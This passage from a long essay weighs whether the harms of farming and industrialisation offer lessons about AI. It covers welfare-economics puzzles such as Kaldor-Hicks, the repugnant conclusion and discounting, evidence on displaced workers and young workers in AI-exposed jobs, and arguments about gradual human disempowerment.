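Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker test to get round this. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive in Britain. Repeal hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Under their test, repeal was an improvement if the bread-buyers could have compensated the landowners and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually paid. According to Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether to pay was a political question outside an economist's expertise.

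Suppose 9,000 farmers move onto the land of 1,000 foragers. Each farmer gains one sack of grain a year, and each forager loses food worth four sacks. The farmers could hand over 4,000 sacks and keep 5,000, so the migration passes a test that asks only whether the winners could compensate the losers. But the foragers go hungry unless the farmers actually hand over the grain. *Welfare economics*, a post on the economics blog Interfluidity, points out that nobody can eat a "potential" improvement. It also gives the argument for the test, that economists can measure how much a society produces, while how to share it is a dispute about values. Between distant generations, even theoretical compensation makes no sense, because people today cannot send grain to people who lived in 8000 BC.

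The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the Kaldor-Hicks test can also give contradictory results when a change brings more of one good and less of another, as farming did with grain and game. Suppose each of Adam's meals takes two units of meat and one of grain, and each of Eve's takes one of meat and two of grain. Foraging yields 12 units of meat and 9 of grain, and Adam gets one meal and Eve four. Farming yields 9 of meat and 12 of grain, and Adam gets four meals and Eve one. After a change to farming, Adam could give Eve enough for the four meals she had before and still eat two himself, one more than he had under foraging. After a change back to foraging, Eve could give Adam enough for his four meals and still eat two, one more than she had under farming. By this test, each way of life is therefore an improvement on the other.

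Total and average welfare at least give a definite answer, though people react to them differently. The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that farming brought thousands of years of worse health. One reader replied that by AD 1000 there were probably more well-off people than there had been people in 10,000 BC. Another answered that this was little comfort to anyone whose life was about to get worse.

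The total also depends on where 0 lies, the point at which a life stops being worth living, and nobody knows how to measure that. If it were at 5.6 on this scale, each forager's life would be worth 4.4 and each farmer's 0.4, so farming would lower the total from 22 million to 20 million. The average depends on the period it covers. Suppose 400 generations of 50 million farmers live at 6, and each later generation has 5 billion people living at 15. After three of these later generations, the average over everyone since farming began is 9.9, just below the foragers' 10. After four, it is 10.5.

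Some philosophers would count only the people who exist whichever way things go. On this view the 50 million farmers do not count, and farming was bad if it hurt the 5 million foragers and neither good nor bad if it did not affect them. Jan Narveson summed up the idea by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". John Broome argues that this neutrality cannot be right. If adding a person at welfare 6 makes the world neither better nor worse, and adding someone at 8 does not either, then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good. Yet the world with the happier person is plainly better.

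(All five tests, as people usually apply them, leave out farm animals. Counting chickens could change the result.)

### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if we judge populations by adding up welfare, then for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives "barely worth living". He called this the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains why it is hard to avoid. In the invented case, adding up welfare ranks 50 million farmers at 6 above the original foragers, but it would also rank 500 million people at 0.2 above them.

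Rejecting the total view does not solve the problem, because Parfit reached the same conclusion by small steps. His argument starts with 5 million people at a welfare level of 10. Another 5 million are then added in an empty country, with a welfare of 4. They are glad to be alive and harm nobody, so the world seems no worse. If resources are then shared so that all 10 million have 8, the average rises from 7 to 8 and the inequality disappears, which seems better. It follows that 10 million people at 8 are better than 5 million at 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population at just above 0 is better still.

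In both Parfit's argument and the shift to farming, a larger, worse-off population replaces a small one. In Parfit's argument, though, the better-off give something up and the worst-off gain, which is why the sharing step looks attractive. Foragers who lost a riverbank to farmers were not sharing with poorer people in a way that made everyone more equal, and their loss may not have raised anyone's living standard for long. The farmers' lives in the invented case are also well above 0, so someone could accept that trade and still refuse Parfit's.

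Parfit was also comparing two populations in isolation, with everything else equal, whereas early farming populations shaped the generations that followed. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion absurd can still defend farming because it made possible the long and prosperous lives of the past two centuries. That defence gives no reason to welcome a large, poor population for its own sake.

The alternatives to the total view have their own absurd results. If only average welfare matters, a world containing one person in constant torment gets better when millions of people in slightly milder torment join them. Broome and others would subtract a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding them up. With a critical level of 7, adding fifty people at 6 makes the world worse by 50, while adding one tormented person at −10 makes it worse by only 17, so adding the tormented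 person would be better. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, say the problem affects every moral theory in which welfare matters at all, not just utilitarianism.

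### Did farming benefit the people who came later?

It is hard to say that farming benefited people now living in rich countries. To benefit someone usually means to leave them better off than they would otherwise have been, and without farming none of these people would have been born. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, and conception even seconds later would probably have produced somebody else. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives a smaller example, the Erasmus programme, which sends students to universities abroad. The European Commission estimates that it may have led to more than a million births.

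Parfit describes a community that uses up its natural resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the choice changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live badly later would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off. Most people still think the choice was wrong, but it is hard to say whom it harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

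The problem applies to farming's harms as well as its benefits. The starving girl in Harari's argument would not have existed if people had remained foragers. So neither she nor a well-fed person today can easily claim that farming made them worse or better off than they would have been. Only people who were already alive when the change reached them can make such a claim. An adult forager who lost a hunting ground was worse off than she would have been, and so was a handloom weaver whose pay collapsed.

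*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several answers philosophers have given to the problem. David Boonin accepts that if a person's life is worth living, the choice that led to their existence does them no wrong. Parfit thought it made no difference whether the people in two possible futures were the same, so the better future is the one where people live better. His view makes sense of the ordinary belief that farming was good for humanity, but it also raises again the question of how to compare populations of different sizes.

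Another proposal redefines harm so that an act harms people if it causes them to fall below a decent minimum, whether or not they would have existed without it. The hungry girl then has a complaint, although it is hard to say against whom, since nobody planned the spread of farming. The length of the bad period would also matter, because every generation of farmers that fell below the minimum would have its own complaint, and the comfort of a later generation would not cancel it.

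### Should later welfare count for less?

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones, a practice known as discounting. With a yearly rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of

1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for 37 per cent of its size, and one 10,000 years away counts for about 10⁻⁴³. If ten billion people living 10,000 years from now each gained the whole value of a good life, their combined gains would count for about 10⁻³³ of one such life today, so at this rate one farmer's toothache in 8000 BC would outweigh everything good in the modern world.

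Discounting money is reasonable, because money invested now usually grows and because richer people gain less from an extra pound. Discounting welfare itself is much harder to defend. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though he allowed for the greater uncertainty of distant effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible". The economist Roy Harrod called it a "polite expression for rapacity".

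Discounting also favours older living people over younger ones. At 3 per cent a year, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, according to Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012).

Economists who defend discounting, or giving less weight to later generations, have a serious argument. Because investment produces more than was put in, a rule that weighs all generations equally can require early, poor people to give up a great deal for later, rich ones. A positive discount rate protects the early generations, but it can also leave the late ones destitute. In a simple model economy that depends on capital and a resource that runs out, consumption under the best plan falls towards zero in the long run with discounting and grows indefinitely without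 it.

If the aim is to protect people who are badly off, it seems better to give extra weight to the badly off than to weight people by when they live. Early farmers would then count for more because they were hungry, and a hungry generation in the distant future would get the same protection.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen offers a different defence, arguing that a generation may be partial towards people close to it, much as parents are towards their own children. This might justify caring more about our grandchildren than about people 10,000 years from now. But it cannot settle whether farming was worth it, because an early farmer and a person today could each fairly favour their own generation over the other's.

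### Is it better for progress to come sooner?

Even without discounting, speeding up progress may not add to total welfare. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers bringing all kinds of progress forward by one year. Suppose the quality of life is 10 this year and rises by 1 each year, and humanity ends after five years. The total is 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 60. With progress a year ahead, if the end comes on the same date as before, perhaps because of an asteroid, the five years run from 11 to 15 and the total is 65. If progress causes the end, for example through a weapon that somebody was bound to invent, the end also comes a year earlier. The remaining four years run from 11 to 14, and the total is 50.

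Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. He argues that historical evidence of rising living standards cannot show that faster progress is good, though he does not claim that progress is bad. On his argument, whether humanity gained by starting to farm 12,000 years ago instead of 11,000 depends on whether the earlier start also means an earlier end for humanity. Comparing farming with foraging forever is a separate matter, and Ord says the case for progress over stagnation may survive.

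*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* criticises Ord for starting from a curve that generally rises, and so passing over harm that can last for generations during a transition. It adds that his argument assumes that only total welfare matters, regardless of when it occurs. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord does measure the value of the future as the area under such a curve. On this measure, the good years after a dip can outweigh it, however deep it is, if they last long enough. Harari rejects this kind of reasoning.

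### Consent, compensation and fairness

A person may choose a painful operation for the sake of better health later. In a long transition, later generations get the benefits of harm that earlier ones suffered, and the earlier ones can fairly object that nobody asked them. Farmers did not need permission from the foragers whose land they took, and Parliament did nothing for the handloom weavers who asked it for help.

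Later generations cannot bargain with earlier ones, so the philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose how much each generation should save without knowing which generation they belong to. Rawls thought they would choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He expected this rule to require each generation to save until just institutions are secure. After that, nobody has a duty of justice to make their descendants richer. Applied to a transition, the rule would justify some sacrifice for the sake of a decent society, but not unlimited hardship for the sake of wealth. The argument fits farming badly because Rawls mostly assumed a constant population, whereas farming populations grew.

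The first farmers could not have been compensated, because the large gains came thousands of years too late. In industrial Britain, mill owners whose profits were rising could have compensated the weavers in the same towns whose pay was collapsing. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, the owners' ability to pay would count in favour of the power loom even if they paid nothing, but a weaver would see it as a reason to demand the money.

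Some losses still affect people now, including those of the Native American nations that depended on the bison. Their living members would not exist if the slaughter had never happened, so it is hard to say that the slaughter itself made them worse off. The philosopher George Sher suggests that a claim can still pass down, because each generation loses, after its members have come into existence, from the failure to compensate its parents. Jeremy Waldron argues that some old claims to property can weaken as circumstances change. If one group wrongly uses another's waterhole and a drought then leaves both groups needing it, justice may require them to share it. Land that foragers lost now feeds far more people than it once did, which is a reason against returning all of it, but not against paying compensation.

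The main reply to these complaints is that letting every loser veto change would have kept everyone poor. Refusing change also harms people, including the children who would have kept dying as often as foragers' children did. This is a good argument against a veto but a weaker defence of how transitions actually went, because the losers could have asked for less, such as a share of the profits or more time to adjust. Progress also need not begin with a long period of harm. The same online essay cites vaccines and sewers as changes that helped people almost at once.

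The reply also works better for industry than for farming. A weaver's grandchildren could live to see higher wages and safer towns, but a forager who lost her land in 8000 BC would have had to accept the loss for strangers born nearly ten thousand years later. Nobody at the time could have told her that those strangers would be better off.

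## What do displaced workers lose today, and is AI displacing them yet?

Men who lose long-held jobs in mass layoffs earn less for many years and die sooner. When machines took over most telephone operators' work, the women who had those jobs suffered, while younger women found other jobs. AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show up in national figures. But American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do most of the work, though economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

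### Deaths after mass layoffs

Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, so higher death rates among jobless people don't prove that losing a job harms health. To avoid this problem, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied mass layoffs, which don't depend on any one worker's health. They used a sample of Pennsylvania men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce the next year was at least 30 per cent below its earlier peak. They used federal death records up to 2006 to compare death rates among the displaced men with those among similar men who had not lost their jobs in this way.

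In the year after a layoff, the displaced men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If 4 in every 1,000 of these men would normally die in a year, 6 to 8 would die in the year after a layoff. The extra risk shrank over time, but twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent. If it lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Layoffs close to retirement age had little effect.

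A firm could still choose its least healthy workers to lay off. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter also looked at death rates among everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, and the results were consistent with the first ones. The layoffs therefore very likely caused most of the extra deaths.

Lost income seems to explain much of the long-run rise in deaths among displaced men. Their earnings were 15 to 20 per cent lower in the long run. Judging by how death rates vary with earnings, that drop would account for 50 to 75 per cent of the rise, and less steady earnings for another 20 to 25 per cent. Losing health insurance may have mattered too, but the records don't show who lost it.

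Sullivan and von Wachter warn that their figures may overstate the effect on a typical displaced worker because Pennsylvania's recession was severe. They cite mixed results from Europe, where studies found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that older men in the Netherlands who lost their jobs when a firm suddenly closed were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years. European workers often have universal health insurance and smaller losses of earnings, which may reduce the effect on mortality, but that can't explain why Finland differs from Sweden.

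### The telephone operators

The men in Pennsylvania lost their jobs because their firms shrank, but they could look for the same kind of work elsewhere. Telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s had a harder problem because a machine took over their occupation.

In 1920, one of the most common jobs for American women was telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the telephone company that was then the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network so that callers could dial numbers themselves. Cities adopted dialing at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares those that had adopted it with similar ones that had not. Its main sample has 2,846 cities, of which 261 had adopted dialing by 1940.

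After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The job had made up only about 2 per cent of employment in this age group, but turnover was high, so the change may have closed off a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the largest cohorts.

Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website, which let them follow operators who changed their surnames when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood. Ten years later, the operators whose cities had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the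 older ones, left the workforce.

The women who reached working age later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because other jobs grew enough to make up for the loss. Many became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, and some took lower-paid work in places such as restaurants. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers no longer needed at the switchboards. They found no evidence that wages fell, though wage records from the period are limited.

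This is strong evidence, because employment, marriage and schooling had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the switch. It is less clear how far it applies to a technology that affects many occupations at once. A young woman in 1930 could become a typist because typing was not being automated at the same time. Jobs also recovered less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

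AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching fully because so much of its other work had grown up around the operators, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Even a task that looks easy to automate can be hard to remove from a business. But once the change reached a city, it happened abruptly, and the women who had expected to make a career of the job had little time to prepare.

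### Housewives and household appliances

Neither study measured whether people felt their lives had lost purpose. Stevenson looks for evidence on this in housework, where machines took over much of the work without cutting anyone's income.

Before washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food, many women spent their days washing clothes by hand, beating rugs and cooking from raw ingredients. Appliances could have freed much of that time, but at first they mostly led people to expect whiter clothes, tidier rooms and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers combined did around 2011.

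Housework had become less necessary, and Stevenson argues that many women could no longer see the point of it. In 1963 the writer Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". She did not blame the appliances, and urged women to use the time they saved for education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. By the end of the century 60 per cent of American women were in the labour force, up from less than a third. The feminist Germaine Greer thought this was only a partial answer, because women now had to prove their worth through a career instead of a spotless house.

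Stevenson's account is plausible, but it is an interpretation of history and much weaker evidence than the studies of layoffs and operators. She relies on Friedan for evidence of the loss of purpose, and doesn't compare women who got appliances early with women who got them late. Women also entered paid work as legal and social barriers fell, so some would have taken jobs even without washing machines. Still, the case shows that a technology can remove the purpose from people's work without reducing their income, and that a new role may take decades to develop. For housewives, that role was often a paid job, and AI may now take over paid jobs.

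### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a closely watched study of AI and jobs, uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by how "exposed" they are, meaning how much of their work a language model could speed up, and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

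The study found no sign of widespread job losses across all ages. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. If the more exposed occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones, 100 of these young workers' jobs in November 2022 would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

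The gap has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent by the same measure. The first version of the study gave 13 per cent, but it used a different calculation, so comparing 13 with 19 overstates the change. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from young people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

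With AI, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, while people looking for their first job have had more trouble. This is almost the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators, where the women already in the job lost most and those who came later adapted. The findings on deaths after layoffs therefore have little bearing on these young workers, most of whom were never hired for the jobs in question. Their loss may come later. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that entry jobs give people training and a route to promotion as well as a wage.

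### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. Some of the difference between more and less exposed jobs appeared before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

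But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are a weak explanation for all of it. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the software industry cannot explain it either. Neither interest rates nor the spread of remote work would obviously hurt young workers most in jobs where people use AI to replace their own effort.

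Government records show a similar pattern. According to *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, while it held steady in less exposed ones. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring began to fall immediately, which supports a link with ChatGPT. But the timing is also a reason for doubt, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within months.

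Meng and Chen asked whether young workers had fared this badly before. They used the same kind of government records to compare average employment in the year to September 2022 with employment in the last quarter of 2025. The table gives the changes in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
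| Workers aged 35–44 | +2.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |

Exposed industries did worse than others for both age groups, so the last step is to subtract the older workers' difference from the younger workers'. That leaves −17.8, or about 16 per cent. Meng and Chen did the same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before generative AI, and got −16.8 and −19.3.

Young workers in these industries therefore seem to suffer whenever employers cut hiring, whatever the cause. But the earlier falls came with recessions, in which older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. From 2023 to 2025 American businesses increased their output by about 3 per cent a year, and older workers' jobs held up. The recent gap is larger than Meng and Chen found in most periods without a downturn. But when they randomly reassign the "exposed" label among industries in the same broad sector,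 a gap this large turns up about 12 times in 100. In a separate household survey the gap was 12.7 points, but it shrank to 2 points when they weighted the data differently.

Studies that look at which firms use AI disagree about its effects on workers. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, and another that found more hiring of junior software engineers at firms that adopted the coding tool Copilot. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, matched their answers to official records, and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. That study dates from 2025, when the tools were weaker. All such comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may be more likely to do so.

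AI probably explains some of the young workers' losses, but nobody can yet say how much. Its effect on total employment must still be small. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between AI and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly. In an October 2026 analysis, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

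The latest national figures point the same way. Unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist quoted in the article says the country needs fewer new jobs than before because its workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Low unemployment doesn't prove that nobody has lost work to AI, since people who stop looking for a job, like the telephone operators who left the workforce, don't count as unemployed.

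### Pay and the labour share

Workers can also lose out while keeping their jobs, if the gains from new technology go to the owners of firms. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 per cent of what businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of income in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

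The bureau's annual figures imply that between 2022 and 2025 output per hour rose by 7.7 per cent, while hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 3.7 per cent. Pay also lagged behind output during Britain's Engels' pause, but for decades. As in that case, some of the recent gap may have arisen because the prices workers pay rose faster than the prices of what businesses sell.

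Pay has since weakened further. Average hourly wages rose 3 per cent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose 3.7 per cent.

Most of the fall in the labour share happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. The share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. So at least nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 were gone by the 2010s. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving well-paid manufacturing work abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. AI may have contributed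 to the last point or two of the fall, but the share has moved by that much before without AI.

One study does claim a direct effect on wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. It found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no effect on employment. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

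Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer jobs for the young and no clear effect on base pay. The two results are hard to reconcile, because an occupation's average pay should rise if firms hire fewer beginners, who earn least. Edlich and Slok also found the largest losses among service workers and the lowest paid, and none among top earners. Something else may have slowed low-paid workers' wages after 2023, when the labour market was still settling after the pandemic. The payroll records deserve more weight because they follow individual workers and firms more closely.

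### Standing and purpose

There is much less evidence about how AI affects people's standing and sense of purpose. Polls show growing worry. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, according to a Quinnipiac University poll cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*. Among the youngest workers, Gallup found that excitement about AI had dropped 14 points in a year and anger had risen 9 points, to 31 per cent. These polls measure what people fear, which partly reflects the headlines they read. They can't show whether people who use AI at work feel less skilled or less needed.

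In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations that depend on knowledge from books and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge people pick up on the job. If AI is the cause, the book knowledge that is new graduates' main asset has lost some of its value, while their older colleagues' experience has not. The older workers' standing may even rise for a time. But it is not clear how the next generation will gain that experience if firms hire fewer beginners. Britain's framework knitters had a related complaint when employers hired people without an apprenticeship.

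Stevenson expects office work to follow the course of housework. Managers may ask for more reports, faster and better polished, before anyone gets more free time. Later, people who took pride in careful work may find that it no longer impresses anyone, because AI can produce something acceptable in minutes. This is a prediction by analogy, and its first part should be easy to check against records of working hours.

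How much purpose people lose with a job also depends on the job. Skilled workers tend to find more meaning in their work than other workers, and research that Stevenson cites found that lower-income workers reported a greater sense of purpose after they retired. This suggests that a software developer or a translator could lose more purpose than a warehouse worker, even if the warehouse worker had much more trouble paying the rent. It doesn't show that low-paid workers would be happy to lose their jobs, because retired people usually have a pension and a respected place in society, which a laid-off worker may lack.

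## How far does the comparison support optimism about advanced AI?

Past transitions give some reason to expect long-run gains from advanced AI, but a weaker one than optimists usually suggest. Farming and industry are only two cases, and both kept human labour necessary, which advanced AI might not. Ordinary people gained from industry partly because employers and governments needed their work. History is better evidence for a period in which many people will be worse off than it is for long-run gains.

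### What optimists can claim

Optimists can point out that predictions of lasting ruin have so far been wrong. Machines destroyed whole trades, yet people now live longer and richer lives than their ancestors. Schlott appeals to this history and thinks it can guide people even when AI feels unprecedented.

Stevenson makes a more specific comparison, to engines, which outperformed human muscle much as future AI might outperform human thought. Strength had been a source of income, power and standing, so its loss of value changed families and communities as well as wages. Many people suffered, but few would argue that engines left humanity worse off. Work became more comfortable and often more interesting. As American farms came to need fewer workers, families could keep their children in school, which prepared them for less physical and better-paid jobs.

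Stevenson also explains why the comparison may fail. Engines made strength less valuable but thinking more valuable, so people could move to work that relied on thinking. AI that outperforms people at thinking may leave them no comparable skill to turn to. Even in the earlier change, men whose skills were manual struggled to find the same standing in the new economy, and many who lost steady work also withdrew from their families and neighbourhoods.

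Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, looks at institutions instead of skills. He lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that none was a "singularity", a break so sharp that familiar laws and ways of governing stop working. Printing spread over decades, and societies learned to govern it. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, but deterrence and treaties have let most people live normally.

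This is evidence that societies can survive an upheaval, not that people benefit from it. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. States and markets absorbed it, but epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas. Makrehchi does not promise a good outcome either. He expects AI's ordinary effects to be governable and its worst possible effects to be catastrophic, and he thinks the outcome depends more on institutions than on the technology.

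Other optimists dispute how bad the past was. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that capitalists kept all the gains from industry. Crafts's estimate that the labour share barely changed gives this some support, but it doesn't refute the evidence about handloom weavers or child deaths in the towns. ITIF also ties the prediction that AI will benefit only the rich to an anti-capitalist agenda, but people's motives for making a prediction don't show whether it is right.

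### A bad period first

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, David Manheim accepts that farming and industry brought long-run gains. He argues that they first harmed most of the people they affected, and he expects AI to do the same. To find more cases, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and it listed farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and, as a single item, electricity, computing and telecommunications.

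When Manheim asked about near-term effects, ChatGPT listed only benefits, such as cheap, strong tools. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each technology had at first been bad for most of the people it affected, and ChatGPT made such a case for all five. He acknowledges that this was a leading question, that ChatGPT had information about his earlier work, and that he had reached his conclusion before looking for more evidence. These cases are therefore suggestions to check.

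Some of these examples look doubtful. ChatGPT itself called the case against metal tools "less clean", because they helped farmers and craftsmen right away. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites research suggesting that iron spread power more widely. Bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it, but iron could arm whole armies, and economic inequality fell. One of Manheim's readers also pointed out that electricity and telephones helped the people who got them almost immediately.

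Manheim thinks some technologies, from vaccines to washing machines, are good from the start because they meet a need directly. Technologies that change production, or help some groups organise, tend to benefit the powerful first. AI could be either kind, since the same system might help find a drug and replace a clerk. He also warns against judging AI by its early effects, because at first farming brought more food and industry brought jobs. On that view, AI's small effect on total employment so far is weak evidence about its later effects.

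Manheim puts the odds at 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent, that people will widely agree there was a period when AI clearly did more harm than good. These odds apply only if superintelligent AI arrives and its supporters agree that the world of 2040 is at least moderately good. He gives no odds for that good outcome. He also allows that the change could be so fast that, for example, governments pay everyone an income before the jobs disappear.

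### Why industry's gains reached ordinary people

Manheim's bad period might never end if the conditions that ended earlier ones no longer hold. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they could not function without human participation. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies needed living followers, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. Votes, strikes and boycotts matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

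Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the sums, but somebody has to decide which sums to do. AI that could also make such decisions would reduce the need for people in almost every kind of work at once. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens, and it could police them with machines that always follow orders.

None of this requires AI systems to rebel. A firm that replaces its workers with AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and states fear falling behind each other. One institution may not be able to correct another. If governments share out the profits of AI, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer for some time while this happened, which would hide the problem, and that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

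Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Both take a lot of capital to produce, a few firms and states control them, and whoever collects the income doesn't much need the wider population. In many countries with valuable resources, rulers live off them and neglect schools, health and ordinary businesses, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live off AI to be tempted to do the same.

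A simple model shows why the end of Engels' pause may be a poor guide. In Allen's account, wages rose once Britain had enough capital for its workers to use. Suppose that output is √(capital × workers) and that each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so that workers together earn half of all output. Suppose also that AI systems do the same work as people, and that the owners of those systems receive the systems' share of the earnings.

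| | Capital | Human workers | AI workers | Output | Pay per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| More capital | 400 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
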